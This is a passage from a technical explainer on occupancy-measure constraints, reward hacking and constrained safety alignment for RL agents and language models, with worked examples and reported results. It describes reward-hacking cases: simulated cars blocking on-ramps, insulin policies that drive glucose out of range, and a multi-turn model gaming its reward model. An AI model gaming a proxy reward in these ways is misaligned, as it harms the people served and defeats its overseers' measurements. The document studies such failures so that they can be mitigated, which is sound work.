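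In the two-room example, let each step in L cost 1 and let the discounted budget be 3, which corresponds to d(L) ≤ 0.3. Moving from C to L requires a budget of at least 0.9, because the agent can leave after one step. Staying in L requires at least 1.9. An agent that chooses L whenever the budget allows spends steps 1 to 3 in L, leaves for two steps and returns for step 6. It has then used 2.97 of its budget and has to wait in C for a long time. This agent stays within the budget in every run, whereas the CORSDICE policy does so only on average.

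With random transitions, this way of tracking the budget can leave the agent in a state where every action would exceed what remains of it. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update, which adjusts the budget to the state the agent actually reaches and guarantees that the limit holds on average. They report that their method matches or beats leading alternatives on DSRL and on a ship navigation task built from historical traffic in the Singapore Strait. They also say that COptiDICE performs poorly on recent benchmarks. Their method still learns Q_C from the log, so it too will treat an action as safe if its dangers never appear there.

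## Do occupancy constraints carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Each transition adds the chosen token to the text.

### Occupancy of text

Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the probability of reaching it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because answers end, we can drop the discount factor. The occupancy of a finished text y is then the probability that the model produces it, and a limit on any class B of outputs is linear:

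Σ d(y) ≤ κ, summed over the texts y in B.

A language model's state already contains the full history, so rules about order don't need added flags like the hospital robot's. The rule "Never suggest a dose before asking about allergies" just forbids another class of texts.

The occupancy LP has too many states to solve directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Nobody can list the texts in B either, so a classifier has to recognise them, and any harmful text it misses does not count towards the limit.

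What the limit allows also depends on the starting distribution, which here is the distribution of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a request for help with a crime, a model that always complies with such requests and is otherwise harmless meets a 0.1% limit on harmful answers. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each type of prompt, and the constraints are still linear.

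### Reward hacking as a shift in occupancy

Developers usually train language models on a proxy reward, such as a model of which answers people prefer. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on what the designer wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or the language model before reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

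In the traffic simulation, the true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves the cars on the ramps stuck.

Such policies visit states that were rare under the base policy, so limiting the change in occupancy should help. Let d₀ be the base policy's occupancy measure, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under d₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

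true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √( (1−r²)·χ²(d‖d₀) ) ],

where both gains are relative to the base policy. To prove it, shift each reward so that its mean under d₀ is zero, and consider the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under d₀, this difference has mean zero and variance 1−r². Its mean under d is therefore its sum weighted by d − d₀, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by the square root in the formula.

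Suppose the base policy chooses L with probability 0.1 at every step, as the trusted policy did earlier. The proxy reward is 1 for each step in L. The true reward is also 1 if the agent then leaves L, but −1 if it stays. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy is 0.79.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
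| Base policy | 0.09 | 0.072 | – | – |
| Choose L with probability 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.108 | at least 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Switch rooms at every step | 0.474 | 0.474 | at least −0.006 | 0.402 |
| Always choose L | 0.9 | −0.9 | at least −1.11 | −0.972 |

The policy that always chooses L is a reward hack, and the bound correctly gives it no guarantee. But the policy that switches at every step gets no guarantee either, even though it earns the most true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

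The χ² divergence is also far more sensitive to rare dangers than the KL divergence. In the earlier example of a rare disastrous state, the KL divergence was only 0.082, but the χ² divergence is about 100. The hard cap d ≤ C·d₀ keeps χ² at or below C−1, so it also bounds how far an agent's hacking can go.

### Estimating the divergence, and the results

To turn the bound into a training objective, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ². They also train a discriminator network to distinguish states and actions visited by the current policy from those visited by the base policy. At its optimum, the discriminator outputs ln(d/d₀), so the exponential of its output estimates the ratio d/d₀. The algorithm subtracts λ/√χ² times this ratio from the proxy reward at each step, improves the policy with PPO, and retrains the discriminator. The adjusted reward is the pseudo-reward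 for this objective, in the sense of Junyu Zhang and colleagues.

They compared this with the usual penalty in language-model training, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
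|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The largest difference was in insulin dosing, where the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. With the action-level penalty, the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, and over time the simulated patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

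Choosing the best weight required measuring the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do. The theorem suggests a weight of √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but r also depends on the true reward. In the two-room example the suggested weight is 0.177, slightly above the range of 0.059 to 0.175 in which the switching policy would rank above both the base policy and the hack.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a similar penalty in small grid worlds, with ten training seeds each. It looked for a penalty weight that ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking policy. In many cases no such weight existed, because a weight large enough to suppress the hack also suppressed the real improvement.

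### When do action and occupancy penalties coincide?

If the model gives one answer to each prompt, we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy density ratio equals the ratio of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on occupancy and on action probabilities are then identical for every f-divergence, so for language-model answers they compared only KL with χ². The base model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the χ² penalty 16.94.

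Over many steps, small changes in action probabilities can add up. Suppose the base policy leaves a safe room with probability 1% per step and then stays in a dangerous room permanently. With γ = 0.99, it spends 50% of its discounted time in the dangerous room. Doubling the probability to 2% raises this to 66%, but the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the safe room is only 0.004. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty on the average action-level f-divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In the proof, they choose the discount factor after the penalty, so they can always make runs long enough for small changes to matter.

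Adding up the action-level KL over a run gives better protection than averaging it, because the discounted total is never less than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. In this example, the total is 0.13 and the occupancy divergence is 0.06.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the discounted total equals the occupancy KL for text generated token by token. The density ratio of a text is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Their proof assumes deterministic transitions, but the argument also covers an agent that uses tools with random outputs, if the transcript records those outputs. Their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio.

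An occupancy KL penalty on complete transcripts is therefore not new for language-model agents. The penalty changes if the state leaves out some of the history, for example by recording only the contents of a database. A designer may want this, since an agent can reach the same database contents with differently worded commands. The χ² penalty differs even for complete transcripts, because χ² divergences compound across tokens, whereas KL divergences add. If the χ² divergence for every token is 0.1, the total over 100 tokens is 10, but the χ² divergence between the distributions of complete texts is about 13,800.

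Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice of penalty to matter more once developers trained models over whole conversations. In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reported that reward hacking persisted in a model trained over many turns with simulated users. The model's score from the reward model kept rising, while its results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then fell. The paper's remedy penalises particular habits, such as asking several questions at once, so it does not test occupancy penalties.

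### Constrained alignment by dualisation

Single-turn training also makes safety limits much easier to handle. Let r(x,y) score the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x, and let g(x,y) score its safety. A common formulation maximises average helpfulness minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, while requiring average safety to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin b. If h(x,y) is the safety score minus the required average, the constraint is that h averages at least zero.

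For a given multiplier λ, the best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( [r(x,y) + λh(x,y)]/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this policy into the objective eliminates it, just as Sikchi and colleagues eliminated the occupancy measure. What remains is

D(λ) = β · E_x ln E_y exp( [r(x,y) + λh(x,y)]/β ),

with prompts x from the training set and answers y from the reference model. This function is convex and has one unknown per constraint, whereas the value LP has one per state. Its slope at λ is the average of h under the policy for that λ, so at a minimum with λ > 0 the policy meets the constraint exactly.

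In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) find the multiplier λ before training instead of adjusting it during training. They sample answers from the reference model, score them, and choose the λ that minimises D(λ). They then train the model once on the combined reward r + λg. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, they used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and tried eight safety margins. The predicted safety improvements closely matched those of the trained models.

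About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt the multiplier was too high, especially for large margins. This is likely because a small sample contains few of the very safe answers that would receive the most weight.

A small error in the multiplier can have a large effect when β is small. Suppose there are two possible answers, a useful but unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a safe one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time, which is also the limit. The right multiplier is 1, as in the two-room example.

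| Multiplier | Unsafe answers, β = 0.5 | Unsafe answers, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 76% |

The closed form also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, which a real network cannot. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Botong Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore return to an iterative method, starting from the one-shot multiplier. In each round, they sample 64 answers from the current model for each of 600 prompts, adjust the multiplier according to the measured safety, and train the model for one pass through the data.

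They tested safety margins from 3 to 9 on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones, while the iterative method stayed closer to all of them and gave more helpful answers at the same level of safety. In another test, a model had to meet margins for both harmlessness and humour. It generally met both across 14 combinations of margins, and the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 when both margins were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.

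The theory does not explain the iterative method's advantage. Botong Zhang and colleagues bound the errors in reward and safety by a multiple of √ν for both methods, where ν measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy. The iterative method's bound also depends on the curvature of D.

Other methods update the model and the multiplier together, which can cause the oscillation described earlier. Yining Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use optimistic updates to address this. They prove that the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the best policy if the method can adjust answer probabilities directly. With a neural network, it converges to a neighbourhood of that policy whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the model gives to any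 answer. For long texts this probability is extremely small.

They first tested both methods on the two-answer example above with β = 0.05, and only the optimistic method converged to the limit. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with both methods, using step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and earned more reward. This is good evidence that it is robust to large steps, but it doesn't show whether it would beat an ordinary method with well-chosen steps. The version they ran combined PPO with an optimistic multiplier update, so it differed slightly from the algorithm in the theorem.

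The main tests in all three papers used the same safety model for training and evaluation, so they show that the methods can control that model's score. A constraint on the average score, like a cost budget, permits rare, severe failures. A designer can limit these by replacing the score with a cost of 1 for each severely harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The constraint then limits the probability of a severely harmful answer.

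### Trees of agents

Language-model agents can also delegate work to other agents, which may delegate in turn. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates permission to work from permission to act. An agent in a sandbox, such as a copy of a code repository with no network access, uses computing time but cannot cause the specified harm. Only agents with authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code or transferring money, count against the risk budget.

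Wang's occupancy LP covers the agents with authority. Its unknown y(i,a) is the expected number of agents of type i that work in mode a, where types might be "planner" and "deployer" and modes might differ in how many agents they create. Each such agent contributes useful work w(i,a), uses computing time c(i,a), and adds r(i,a) to the risk. It also creates an expected M(i,a,j) agents of type j with authority. The program is

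maximise Σ w(i,a) y(i,a)
subject to Σₐ y(j,a) = μ(j) + Σ M(i,a,j) y(i,a) for every type j,
Σ r(i,a) y(i,a) ≤ δ and Σ c(i,a) y(i,a) ≤ C, with no y(i,a) negative.

The equations are flow constraints, with M in place of γP and the starting agents μ in place of (1−γ)μ. One agent can have several successors, so the entries of y sum to the expected number of agents with authority, which can exceed 1. Discounting keeps the total finite in an ordinary MDP, but Wang has to assume that lines of delegation tend to die out under every policy.

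The dual gives a price λ for risk and a price ν for computing time. If V(i) is the value of having another agent of type i, then

V(i) ≥ w(i,a) − λr(i,a) − νc(i,a) + Σ M(i,a,j) V(j) for every i and a,

with equality for every mode in use. With these prices, each agent can decide locally whether to delegate. If creating more agents brings less and less extra value per unit of risk, the best rule is to keep adding agents until that value falls below λ.

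For example, suppose every agent does one unit of useful work and adds 0.001 to the risk. An agent can finish alone or delegate, which creates 0.8 further agents on average. If all agents delegate, one starting agent leads to an average total of 1/(1−0.8) = 5 agents, including itself. A risk budget of 0.003 allows only 3, so agents should delegate five times out of six. The dual variable for the risk budget is 1,000 units of work per unit of risk, so raising the budget by 0.001 allows one more unit of work. With risk weighted at that rate, delegating and finishing alone have equal value, as in the two-room example.

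By the union bound, the chance of any harm in an episode is at most the expected total risk, so the budget δ limits that chance. Some trees will still use much more risk than the average. Wang therefore adds a controller that subtracts each approved action's risk from a shared account before the action runs, and refuses any action whose risk exceeds the balance. In the example above, the controller would approve at most three actions per episode.

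Both guarantees need valid risk estimates for the actions that agents choose. Suppose half of the candidate actions are harmless and half have risk 2r. A monitor that reports r for all of them is right on average, but if a parent agent tends to choose from the risky half, the true risk is up to twice the reported one. Wang's paper assumes valid estimates and does not show how to obtain them. It also assumes that the sandbox works and that the designer has listed every serious harm.

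Wang tested related ideas in two synthetic studies, neither of which solved the occupancy LP or ran a language model. One calculated the chance of harm when each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing it and creates a random number of other agents. When agents created an average of 0.6 others, the chance of harm somewhere in the resulting tree of agents was 1.2%. When they created an average of 1.4, it was 52%. Making each agent 500 times safer lowered the first figure to 0.0025% but lowered the second only to 51%, because a tree that grows forever eventually causes harm however safe each agent is.

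The other study simulated 200,000 episodes in which a parent agent chose the best of several candidates. Counting each candidate's risk when it was created limited the parent to 5 candidates, whereas counting only the chosen candidate's risk let the parent consider 14 and raised average utility by 5.75%. Wang proposes a test with real agents in disposable coding environments and on simulated banking tasks. Until someone runs such a test, there is little evidence that occupancy constraints make language-model agents safer, and few if any other 2026 papers apply these constraints to such agents.
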